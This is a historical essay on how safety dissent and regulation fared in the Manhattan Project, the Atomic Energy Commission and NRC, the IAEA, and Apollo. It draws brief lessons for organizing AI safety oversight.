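In August 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met President Roosevelt, told him that secrecy would lead to a nuclear arms race, and urged him to approach the Soviet Union about international control. Roosevelt seemed to agree. But the next month he and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, rejected the idea in writing and decided to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets.

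The Chicago scientists made a more formal attempt in June 1945. Seven of them, under the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the Interim Committee, the group he chaired to advise on atomic policy. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for a treaty. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan then refused an ultimatum, the United States might still use it, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. They also answered the objection that an unused bomb would waste money, arguing that Americans had paid for large stocks of poison gas without insisting on using them and could accept an unused bomb too.

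Franck took the report to Washington, where officials wrongly told him Stimson was away. He left it with an assistant, and it is unclear whether Stimson ever read it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, had attached a memo that undercut the report. He claimed that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb immediately might save. Byers shows that this was wrong. A military censor later inked out a full sentence, just after the report explained that the scientists had built the bomb so fast because they feared Germany.

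Stimson and the Interim Committee had in effect already rejected the proposal on June 1, ten days before the date on the report, when the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. The committee left the reply to its Scientific Panel, which consisted of four leading physicists: Compton; Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos; Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Berkeley laboratory that worked on enriching uranium; and Enrico Fermi. Three of the four ran laboratories in the project, and Compton's brother sat on the committee they were advising.

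In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered on June 16 that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They reported that their colleagues were divided on this and disclaimed any special competence in political or military questions. They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, the Interim Committee endorsed military use on June 21 but reduced the advice about the Soviets to a suggestion that President Truman mention a new kind of weapon at the coming Potsdam conference.

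There was a serious case against a demonstration. In the *Groves interview* (1963), the general said a demonstration would have given up surprise, and that its supporters cared less than he did about American soldiers' lives. The US government's survey of the bombing campaign concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 without the atomic bombs or an invasion. Historians still argue about that conclusion, and nobody could have been sure of it in June 1945.

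Szilard next tried to petition the president. An early draft of the petition opposed any use of the bomb in the war. The final version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to rule out an attack unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility himself. Szilard and 69 others signed it in Chicago. At least 67 scientists at Oak Ridge signed their own version before the Army stopped it from circulating there, on the grounds that it revealed how close the bomb was to being ready. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition, as Teller recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

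*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, by Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, traces the petition's slow route to Washington. Szilard gave it to Compton on July 19. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves on July 25, and Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on August 1, five days before Hiroshima. An assistant put it in a secret file. A War Department memo of May 1946 explained that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists could express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president had been abroad. Officials were thus citing a channel for dissent that the project had created as a reason to ignore dissent from anywhere else.

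Nichols had in fact recommended sending the papers on to the president, with suitable comments, as a way to control the scientists' activities. He also assured Groves that better-informed scientists supported the current plans. For this he relied on a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that Compton had requested. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| Preferred use of the bomb | Votes | Share |
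|---|---|---|
| Whatever was militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| An experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| A public demonstration but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| No use, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News and World Report* later added the second and third rows and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and a chance to surrender first. Both sums are correct, but only 15 percent chose the option without a demonstration or other restraint, which was closest to what the government did.

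Even a high-ranking official's objection changed nothing. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented from the committee's advice to attack without warning. He then met Truman and argued that the naval blockade made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the invasion carefully.

Truman may not have been the right person to petition. Many historians think he approved the bombing on June 1, after talking to Byrnes, in which case Szilard was more than six weeks late. Wellerstein has since argued that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), from the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard. If so, Truman would have had to intervene to stop a process that was running without him.

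The Army kept the petition classified until 1958. Few of the signers continued in weapons work. Some could not get security clearance, and others did not want to continue. Two lists in the petition's file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven.

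### Safety work that the Army accepted

The project's leaders were much more receptive to warnings about radiation and accidents. In 1942 the Chicago laboratory set up a Health Division under Robert Stone, a radiologist. Its staff limited workers to 0.1 roentgen of external radiation a day, a standard that an American advisory committee had set for X-ray workers before the war. That is roughly one millisievert in modern units, so a worker could receive in a month what many countries now allow in a year. But the staff did enforce the limit, using instruments and medical checks.

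Plutonium was harder because nobody had seen its effects on the human body. The doctors reasoned from radium, which had killed factory workers who painted luminous watch dials, and tested both substances on animals. In 1945 the project cut its provisional limit for plutonium in the body from five micrograms to one. But this effort to protect the project's staff also harmed people outside it. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent, to learn how to estimate workers' exposure from urine samples.

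A much larger danger came up in the summer of 1942, when Teller asked whether a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, soon judged this to be practically impossible. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in full in a 1946 report, using the ratio

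safety factor = energy lost as radiation / energy gained from fusion

A fire could spread only if the factor fell below 1. Even with pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, the lowest value they found was about 1.6, at a temperature of around 100 billion degrees, far above anything a fission bomb could produce. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Compton later wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 never to build the bomb unless the calculations firmly ruled out such a fire. If his memory was right, the answer to this safety question could have stopped the project, although the people responsible for answering it were also building the bomb.

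The record on accidents with nuclear material was worse. Enough plutonium or enriched uranium in the right arrangement starts a chain reaction and releases a burst of radiation. During the war, Los Alamos physicists discovered that workers at Oak Ridge, who did not know what they were handling, might store enough enriched uranium together to start a chain reaction. Feynman later recalled telling the officers there that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes, then let him explain it to the staff.

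Two men at Los Alamos died in accidents of this kind. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core, and he died 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was holding two halves of a metal shell apart around the same core with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then switched from doing such experiments by hand to doing them by remote control. Both accidents happened after Japan had agreed to surrender, so the wartime deadline cannot fully explain them. Physicists had become used to taking risks and kept taking them after the deadline was gone.

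The Army could act on this safety advice and still get its bomb. Exposure limits kept skilled workers healthy, and storage rules protected plants that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Groves could relax his limits on sharing information at Oak Ridge for the sake of production, but relaxing them for the petition would have called the bombing itself into question. The Army filed away the signers' advice about the bomb while relying on their colleagues' advice about radiation. Some of the same people gave both kinds of advice. At least four of the Chicago signers worked in the health section, and J. J. Nickson, a doctor in the biology division, signed both the petition and Franck's report.

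Expertise explains part of the difference. A radiologist knows more than a general about radiation but not about how to end a war, and the Scientific Panel admitted that its own members had the same limitation. But the War Department said it filed the petition away because the decision had already been made, and did not mention expertise. A safety unit inside an AI project could similarly have a good record on security and accidents but no influence over whether the project should continue.

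### Whether the purpose really changed

Wellerstein describes the project as a case of mission creep, in which a weapon meant to deter Germany became one that officials expected to use regardless of what the enemy had. Other historians think officials intended to use the bomb all along. Bernstein argued that Roosevelt always assumed it was a legitimate weapon and that Truman inherited the assumption. Bush told Roosevelt in 1941 that its use might be "determining". In *General Leslie Groves' Statement to the Officers about the Atomic Bomb* (1945), Groves recalled telling the head of DuPont in 1942 that the first country to have the weapon could end the war quickly.

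Makhijani goes further and questions whether Germany was ever the intended target. On May 5, 1943, the committee that oversaw the project discussed where to use the first bomb, and most members favored the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. They reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would learn less from it than the Germans would. Later that year the project chose the B-29, a bomber never intended for Europe, to carry the weapon. In April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* described the bomb's purpose as winning the war sooner and keeping an American lead, and added that the target "was always expected to be Japan".

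The evidence about the target is thin, as Makhijani acknowledges. The 1943 discussion took place long before anyone had a bomb or knew where the war would stand when one was ready. Groves wrote "always" when Germany was about to collapse and Japan was the only enemy left to bomb. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, he later said that Roosevelt had been willing in December 1944 to use the bomb on Germany if the fighting in Europe reached a stalemate, which contradicts his earlier claim.

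The case that officials always expected to use the bomb somewhere is much stronger, and it means the government's purpose changed less than the scientists' did. Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, who had led the team that first isolated plutonium, both told Makhijani in 1995 that they had believed Germany was the target until it surrendered or was close to defeat. Groves had used the fear of a German bomb to motivate them and had kept the discussions about Japan from them. That fear helped recruit the scientists and sped up the project, but none of the orders or minutes these historians cite made continuing the work conditional on the German threat. When that threat disappeared, nobody in charge had a duty to stop and review the work. A Manhattan Project for AI safety founded on fear of a rival could also lack anyone with that duty if the rival stopped being a threat.

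## Nuclear agencies that both promoted and policed a technology

At the start of 1947 the US Army handed its atomic laboratories and plants to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the AEC's five commissioners a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for making weapons. A second act in 1954 kept the weapons work and also required the AEC to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to protect the public from those plants. The AEC kept both new duties for twenty years.

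Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the urgency behind the 1954 act mostly to international rivalry. The country did not yet need nuclear electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union would master it first. Power companies hesitated because the plants would be expensive and an accident could ruin them. The AEC had to win the companies over, and strict safety rules might put them off. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned that unnecessary regulation could end the technology before it got started.

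The next year, the AEC approved a reactor despite doubts from its safety advisers. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison had applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, told the commissioners privately that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's regulatory staff were more hopeful because the company had promised to do tests, and the commissioners approved construction three to one. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress he would attend the groundbreaking. When the governor of Michigan asked for the ACRS report, the AEC refused to give it to him.

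In 1957 Congress wrote the ACRS into law and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on license applications. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it badly wanted, which insured reactor owners against large accident claims. Congressional staff had also considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people.

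### The emergency cooling hearings

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. In the small early reactors, engineers trusted that even if the fuel melted, the radioactivity would be held by the containment, the strong building around the reactor. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although they had experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less. An AEC task force conceded in October 1967 that molten fuel from a large plant might break through the containment. The AEC published the task force's report with a press release that gave no hint of this, and removed the report number that would have made copies easier to get.

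Public safety now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a working reactor. To test it, the AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho called LOFT (for "loss-of-fluid test"), in which researchers would deliberately let the coolant escape. But Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, controlled the money for safety research and also had to deliver the breeder reactor, the commissioners' top priority. When budgets tightened, he cut safety research on ordinary water-cooled reactors from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. A poorly managed contractor and a design change also delayed LOFT. Federal budget officials asked why the AEC needed to spend more on safety research when it was already licensing the plants as safe.

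In late 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the new water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a real plant, with one cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But the calculations engineers used for such accidents had not predicted this result.

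Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, gave a task force under his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, a month to assess the problem. Hanauer soon learned that the researchers had taken the test equipment apart to build a better version, that there was no money to reassemble it, and that eight of the twelve people doing this work were about to lose their jobs. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet. It did not even tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it for Congress, until two members heard about the tests while visiting Idaho. The AEC was reviewing more than fifty plant applications at the time, and President Nixon was about to endorse the breeder reactor.

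In June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the commissioners issued interim rules. Companies had to show by calculation that the metal tubes holding the fuel would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident. They also had to assume that the first emergency water would miss the core. The rules would force a few plants to cut their power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent in two cases. But two of Price's specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, advised that the calculations were too uncertain to base licensing on. Scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the AEC's own laboratories, had found that the tubes could turn brittle after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F, and they doubted that the new limit would always prevent this.

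According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), critics complained that the AEC had shown its zeal for nuclear energy by basing the rules on presumptions. The AEC agreed to public hearings, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Its regulatory staff took part alongside the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. Ford and Kendall (1974) pointed out in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that the board that heard the evidence consisted of AEC employees. The ACRS kept its members away. Its chairman, Siess (1972), explained in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that the public should receive the committee's advice only in written consensus reports.

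Cross-examination nevertheless revealed how divided the AEC's experts were. Rosen and Colmar's advice became public, and Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named more than two dozen colleagues who shared his doubts about the rules. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chair, moved safety research from Shaw to a separate division, and Shaw resigned soon afterward. The final rules, announced that December, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. They kept three of the four interim criteria with changes in wording, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, reasoning that if critical testimony alone could close a reactor, the AEC could never hold hearings on better rules.

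Hanauer privately raised another problem in September 1972, while the hearings were under way. *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (Hanauer, 1972) recommended that the AEC stop approving a compact type of containment that relies on condensing the steam from an accident. Joseph Hendrie, a senior colleague, replied within days that the idea was attractive but that reversing the policy then "could well be the end of nuclear power". Utilities kept building plants with these containments. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 had containments of this type.

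### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin

In 1963 the AEC started a program at Livermore, its weapons laboratory in California, to study how radiation from fallout and other sources affects people. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, ran it, and Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of its groups. The AEC had hired both men to do safety research, and in the fall of 1969 they reached a conclusion the agency disliked.

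Federal guidelines limited the average dose to the population to 0.17 rad a year. Gofman and Tamplin calculated that if everyone in the United States received that dose, about 17,000 more people would get cancer every year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Their reasoning had this form:

extra cancers per year = population × yearly dose × cancers per unit of dose

They estimated the last term from people who had received high doses, and assumed that small doses were proportionally harmful. AEC scientists replied that low doses spread over time probably did less harm, and that nobody could see how the whole country would receive the permitted dose. Most plants released less than 3 percent of what the rules allowed. One commissioner estimated that all the plants running, under construction or planned would together cause less than one extra case a year.

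Both sides could have been roughly right, because the AEC described what plants released, while its critics described what the rules permitted. Radiation experts now commonly assume that the risk of fatal cancer is about 5 percent per sievert. If 200 million people each received 0.0017 sievert a year, that would also give 17,000 fatal cancers a year (200 million × 0.0017 × 0.05), though the same experts warn against applying the figure to tiny doses in very large populations.

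The commissioners considered requiring the laboratory's scientists to clear their public statements, but the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, argued against it, and they left the rebuttal to other scientists. But Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper that called for a halt to new plants. Gofman and Tamplin later said that Batzel had threatened to withhold the travel money. In July 1970 the Washington Post reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff and Gofman two of twelve.

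The AEC answered that budgets had fallen everywhere and that Tamplin's work had a low priority. Its own investigators found no evidence of reprisal, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *The 135th meeting of the Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1970), but Senator Edmund Muskie rejected their report as biased. Retaliation is the most likely explanation, because the cut hit Tamplin far harder than his colleagues and the AEC never seriously argued that his work had lost its value. The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage* recounts that the AEC later threatened to take away Gofman's $250,000 for cancer research, and that he resigned. Gofman had made it harder for other scientists to support him by accusing those who disagreed of incompetence and lying.

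The dispute led to an outside review by the National Academy of Sciences, which Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* traces to Gofman's Senate testimony. In 1972 the academy's committee estimated that the permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year if everyone received it, and called the limit unnecessarily high. By then the AEC had proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold. Its regulatory staff had wanted a larger cut than Gofman and Tamplin first asked for, but the Joint Committee had blocked it early in 1970. The pressure to protect the industry came from Congress as well as from the AEC's managers.

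### A research office limited to safety

Critics had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but the Arab oil embargo of 1973 gave Congress a more urgent reason to act. Walker and Wellock write that Nixon asked for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and moved its weapons and reactor development to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Licensing and safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

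The act also gave the NRC its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, the closest precedent for separating safety research from capability research by law. The office could do or commission any research that the NRC thought necessary for regulation. Congress expected this work to be confirmatory, checking the claims of reactor designers rather than producing safety systems that the NRC would later have to judge. Congress also did not want the office to duplicate the government's laboratories, so the office hired laboratories that belonged to the development agency, and it paid for LOFT.

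This let the NRC choose the research questions and control the money without having to assemble a second set of experts. But it left nobody with a clear duty to look for better safety systems, since the manufacturers were satisfied with the ones they had. In 1977 Congress told the NRC to plan research on improved systems too, loosening the limit after only three years.

LOFT ran its first nuclear test of a large pipe break in December 1978, seven years later than the AEC had once planned. The emergency water reached the core. The fuel tubes peaked at roughly 960°F (515°C), far below the limit, and cooled sooner than the computer programs had predicted. Temperatures in later large-break tests also stayed within the limit. The AEC had been largely right that emergency cooling would work, but in 1971 it lacked the evidence to know that, partly because it had put the breeder first.

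The research also had commercial value. In 1988 the NRC used results from LOFT and other experiments to let companies model accidents more realistically, and some plants could then run at higher power. The office's findings had this effect despite the legal limit on its purpose, but the NRC had no reactors to sell and gained nothing from the extra output.

Less than four months after LOFT's first nuclear test, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and about half its core melted. The AEC and then the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but this accident began with a valve that stuck open. The emergency cooling worked until the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Separating regulation from promotion had not ensured that the NRC studied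 the most important danger. After the accident, the NRC expanded its research on small leaks, fuel damage and hydrogen, and LOFT also tested small leaks.

The office's budget reached roughly $200 million a year in the early 1980s. It then shrank to around $50 million by the late 1990s, as LOFT wound down and utilities stopped ordering reactors. Since 1990 the NRC has had to recover most of its total budget through fees from the companies it regulates. Those companies therefore have a reason to ask Congress for less research, though they don't choose the research itself.

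In 1987 a House subcommittee accused the NRC of being too close to the nuclear industry. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who oversaw the agency's funding, threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it regulated more efficiently. In 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. NRC managers let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's internal watchdog, its inspector general, concluded that the managers had acted largely to save the plant's operator money. The managers had no duty to promote nuclear power, but they still gave too much weight to the operator's costs.

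### Pressure on the NRC since 2024

Congress and the president have since pushed the NRC back toward promotion. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, describes the NRC's work as "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

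That May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order called for proposed rules within nine months and final rules within eighteen, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, so the last deadline fell in November 2026. It also required the NRC to decide on new reactors within eighteen months, cut the ACRS to the legal minimum, and reconsider an assumption Gofman and Tamplin had relied on, that radiation is harmful in proportion to dose even at low levels.

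In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman. No president had removed a sitting commissioner before, and the 1974 act allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The dismissal gave the remaining commissioners reason to fear for their jobs if they resisted the president's program.

Faster licensing is not necessarily less safe, and delaying good reactors also does harm, because other power plants pollute. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues found in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the current reforms were producing real gains in efficiency, but warned that further changes must be carefully targeted to maintain public confidence in the NRC. The law still separates the NRC from the Department of Energy, but both answer to a president who wants more reactors quickly.

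### Whether inspectors must also build

Some of the people who planned the first controls on nuclear technology thought that a body which only policed it would fail. In early 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee on international control, advised by a panel under David Lilienthal, later the AEC's first chairman. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the panel's thinking. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors who only looked for violations would fall behind the engineers they watched, because they would not know what had recently become possible, and that able scientists would avoid such dull work. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives, so that nobody would know more about the danger than its own staff.

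The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it, so the argument about competence was never tested. Hatz reports one explanation for the rejection, that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The proposed authority would also have had the AEC's problem on a larger scale, since it would have run the world's most dangerous plants and judged their safety, with no equally expert body outside it.

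Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 with a weaker form of both duties. Its statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. It advises countries on nuclear power and on uses of radiation in medicine and farming, while a separate department inspects nuclear material. Promotion helps make inspection politically acceptable, because under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and expect access to civilian technology in return. The conflict is also milder than the AEC's was, because the inspectors look for material diverted to weapons, while national regulators license reactors.

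The IAEA's best-known failure came from limited access. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center but checked only what Iraq had declared, so they missed a secret weapons program that used other buildings on the same site. A new agreement in 1997 gave inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, and the IAEA also began testing dust and other samples for traces of undeclared work. The agency hires experts from member states and uses their laboratories, but it does not design weapons or build enrichment plants itself. This is evidence that a control body can stay competent without doing frontier development, at least when the technology is decades old and many governments will lend it people.

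The AEC had the opposite advantages. It employed the best experts and owned the test site, and its researchers had the cooling results within weeks of the tests. It also had critics on its own staff, but they lacked the power to keep their funding, publish quickly or overrule a manager who had a reactor to deliver. Combining promotion and regulation gave the AEC its expertise but also kept it from using much of it. The NRC kept most of that expertise because its research office could hire the developer's laboratories and still set the research questions itself.

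That arrangement would be harder to copy in an AI safety program. Most of the reactors the NRC regulated were variations on designs that changed slowly. Companies had to submit their plans before they could operate, and the government owned the laboratories that checked them. The best AI models change within months, and private companies own most of the computers and employ most of the people who understand them. A public body with access only to finished models could fall behind in the way Acheson and Lilienthal's group feared. It would need early access to models and staff who can run frontier experiments, but the examples of the IAEA and the NRC suggest that it could have both without a duty to build or promote the models.

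## Apollo and NASA: safety offices under schedule pressure

Apollo's managers had much less reason to resist bad news about their spacecraft than the Atomic Energy Commission's managers had to resist bad news about reactors, which they also had to promote. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA, its contractors and the astronauts all wanted the crews to return safely. Yet three astronauts died on the ground in January 1967, during a test that nobody in charge had classed as dangerous.

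### Design choices and early warnings

In July 1962 NASA told North American Aviation, which was building the command module (the crew's cabin), to supply it with pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch (psi). Using a single gas made the system lighter and simpler, and meant the crew wouldn't get the bends if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. According to Discover's *Why Apollo Had a Flammable Pure Oxygen Environment*, NASA thought a crew that acted fast could manage a fire at such low pressure. The earlier Mercury flights had also used pure oxygen without trouble.

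On the launch pad, however, the cabin held oxygen at 16.7 psi, slightly above the outside air pressure. That was more than five times the oxygen pressure in ordinary air, which is about 3 psi, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. Fires had broken out in tests of oxygen-filled cabins in 1962, and another damaged Apollo equipment in April 1966. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the spacecraft, program manager Joseph Shea reviewed the choice of gas in 1965, but most of the studies he had were about fires in space. A General Electric executive warned him about fires on the ground in September 1966.

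The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but worried that it might open by accident in space. The agency left out a fire extinguisher partly because the fumes could poison the crew. Both choices avoided a real danger, but they depended on the designers removing every source of ignition. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) explains that officials thought eliminating the spark was enough because a fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen.

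The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* lists faults in the design, manufacture, installation and inspection of the spacecraft's wiring. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers ordered 623 more after delivery. Technicians who took the cabin apart after the Apollo 1 fire found a wrench socket left inside.

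NASA had learned about North American's poor workmanship more than a year before the fire. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of Apollo, led a review of the company because its work was late and over budget. In *Phillips Report* (1965), he told the company that its quality was below NASA's standards and that its inspectors missed many faults which NASA's inspectors then caught. He also criticized "delayed and compromised" test programs. These problems could have endangered a crew, but he presented them mainly as threats to the schedule and budget. His superior, George Mueller, wrote to the company that his only purpose was to carry out Apollo on time and within planned costs. Both men thought North American could do a better job with fewer people.

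NASA did not tell Congress about the review. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it a month after the fire, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. James Webb, the agency's administrator, had apparently never heard of it. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the review had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had failed to keep Congress informed as the law required. Chessen and Martell recommend Apollo as a model for a national AI program partly because it was open, but Congress first got this review, the harshest official one of Apollo, through an unofficial source.

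A lower-ranking critic, Thomas Baron, had even less success. Baron, an inspector for North American at the launch site, listed examples of poor workmanship and broken safety rules and leaked the list to reporters. The company fired him on January 5, 1967. Much of his evidence was gossip, which made it easy to dismiss, but some company officials later testified that about half of his charges were well grounded.

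### The fire of January 27, 1967

Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in the sealed cabin when a fire started at 6:31 p.m., probably from an electrical arc in wiring near the floor. The rising pressure held the hatch shut and burst the cabin about 15 seconds after the crew first reported the fire. Toxic gases soon made all three men unconscious. Workers needed about five minutes to open the hatches, and the first firemen arrived about four minutes after that.

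Webb appointed a review board on which six of the eight members worked for NASA. Reporters doubted the board could be impartial, but its findings were severe. It called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and found that the organizations responsible for the test's planning, conduct and safety had all failed to recognize this. According to *Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch site, the Kennedy Space Center had special procedures for hazardous tests but did not use them because nobody had classified this test as hazardous.

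The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed overconfidence after years of success with pure oxygen, which explains why so many people, including the astronauts, missed the danger. But the schedule also mattered. Webb told the committee in November 1967 that the redesign used some knowledge NASA already had at the time of the fire but could not apply "without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the example of removing flammable material from the cabin.

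Replacing the materials would certainly have taken time, while a fire was only a possibility, so in Webb's account the work could wait without anyone having to decide that a date was more important than a crew. A deadline creates many choices like this, and each can look reasonable to a manager who sincerely supports safety.

### Safety gains after the deaths

NASA fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, strictly limited flammable materials and set fire to full-scale mock-ups to test the new design. NASA says it filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad, which the spacecraft gradually replaced with pure oxygen in orbit. Popular Science's *Why Did NASA Still Use Pure Oxygen After the Apollo 1 Fire?* says NASA kept pure oxygen in flight because it needed to reach the Moon on schedule. NASA also had a safety reason, which was the risk of the bends.

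NASA also replaced Shea and set up an Office of Flight Safety at headquarters and the field centers, separate from the office that ran the flights. The safety office could review design, manufacturing and testing. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's plans and advise the administrator on hazards.

Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy proposed requiring NASA to report to Congress whenever a contract above $20 million was heading for a cost overrun of 15 percent, or whenever a contractor's problems called for an exceptional review like the one Phillips had led. Under such a rule, NASA's managers would have had no choice about whether to withhold embarrassing findings like his.

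The first crewed Apollo flight moved from February 1967 to October 1968. In May 1967 NASA estimated that the program would cost $472 million (about 2 percent) more than it had expected in 1966, mainly because of the longer schedule. The Senate committee supported the delay but still considered the lunar deadline essential to good management. Brooke and Percy went further and wrote that the date was "more incentive than directive".

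Apollo could absorb the delay because much of the rest of the program was also late. *Chariots for Apollo* notes that the extra months gave the lunar module, the Saturn V rocket, the computers and the simulators time to catch up. NASA then took a different risk to make up time, sending Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968 on the Saturn V's third flight, the first to carry a crew. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline.

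Safety gained influence inside Apollo, a capability program, but only after three astronauts died and under favorable conditions. The Apollo 204 Review Board observed that both safety and mission success required a reliable command module. A better hatch made a Moon landing more likely, so the safety staff did not have to persuade anyone to give up that goal.

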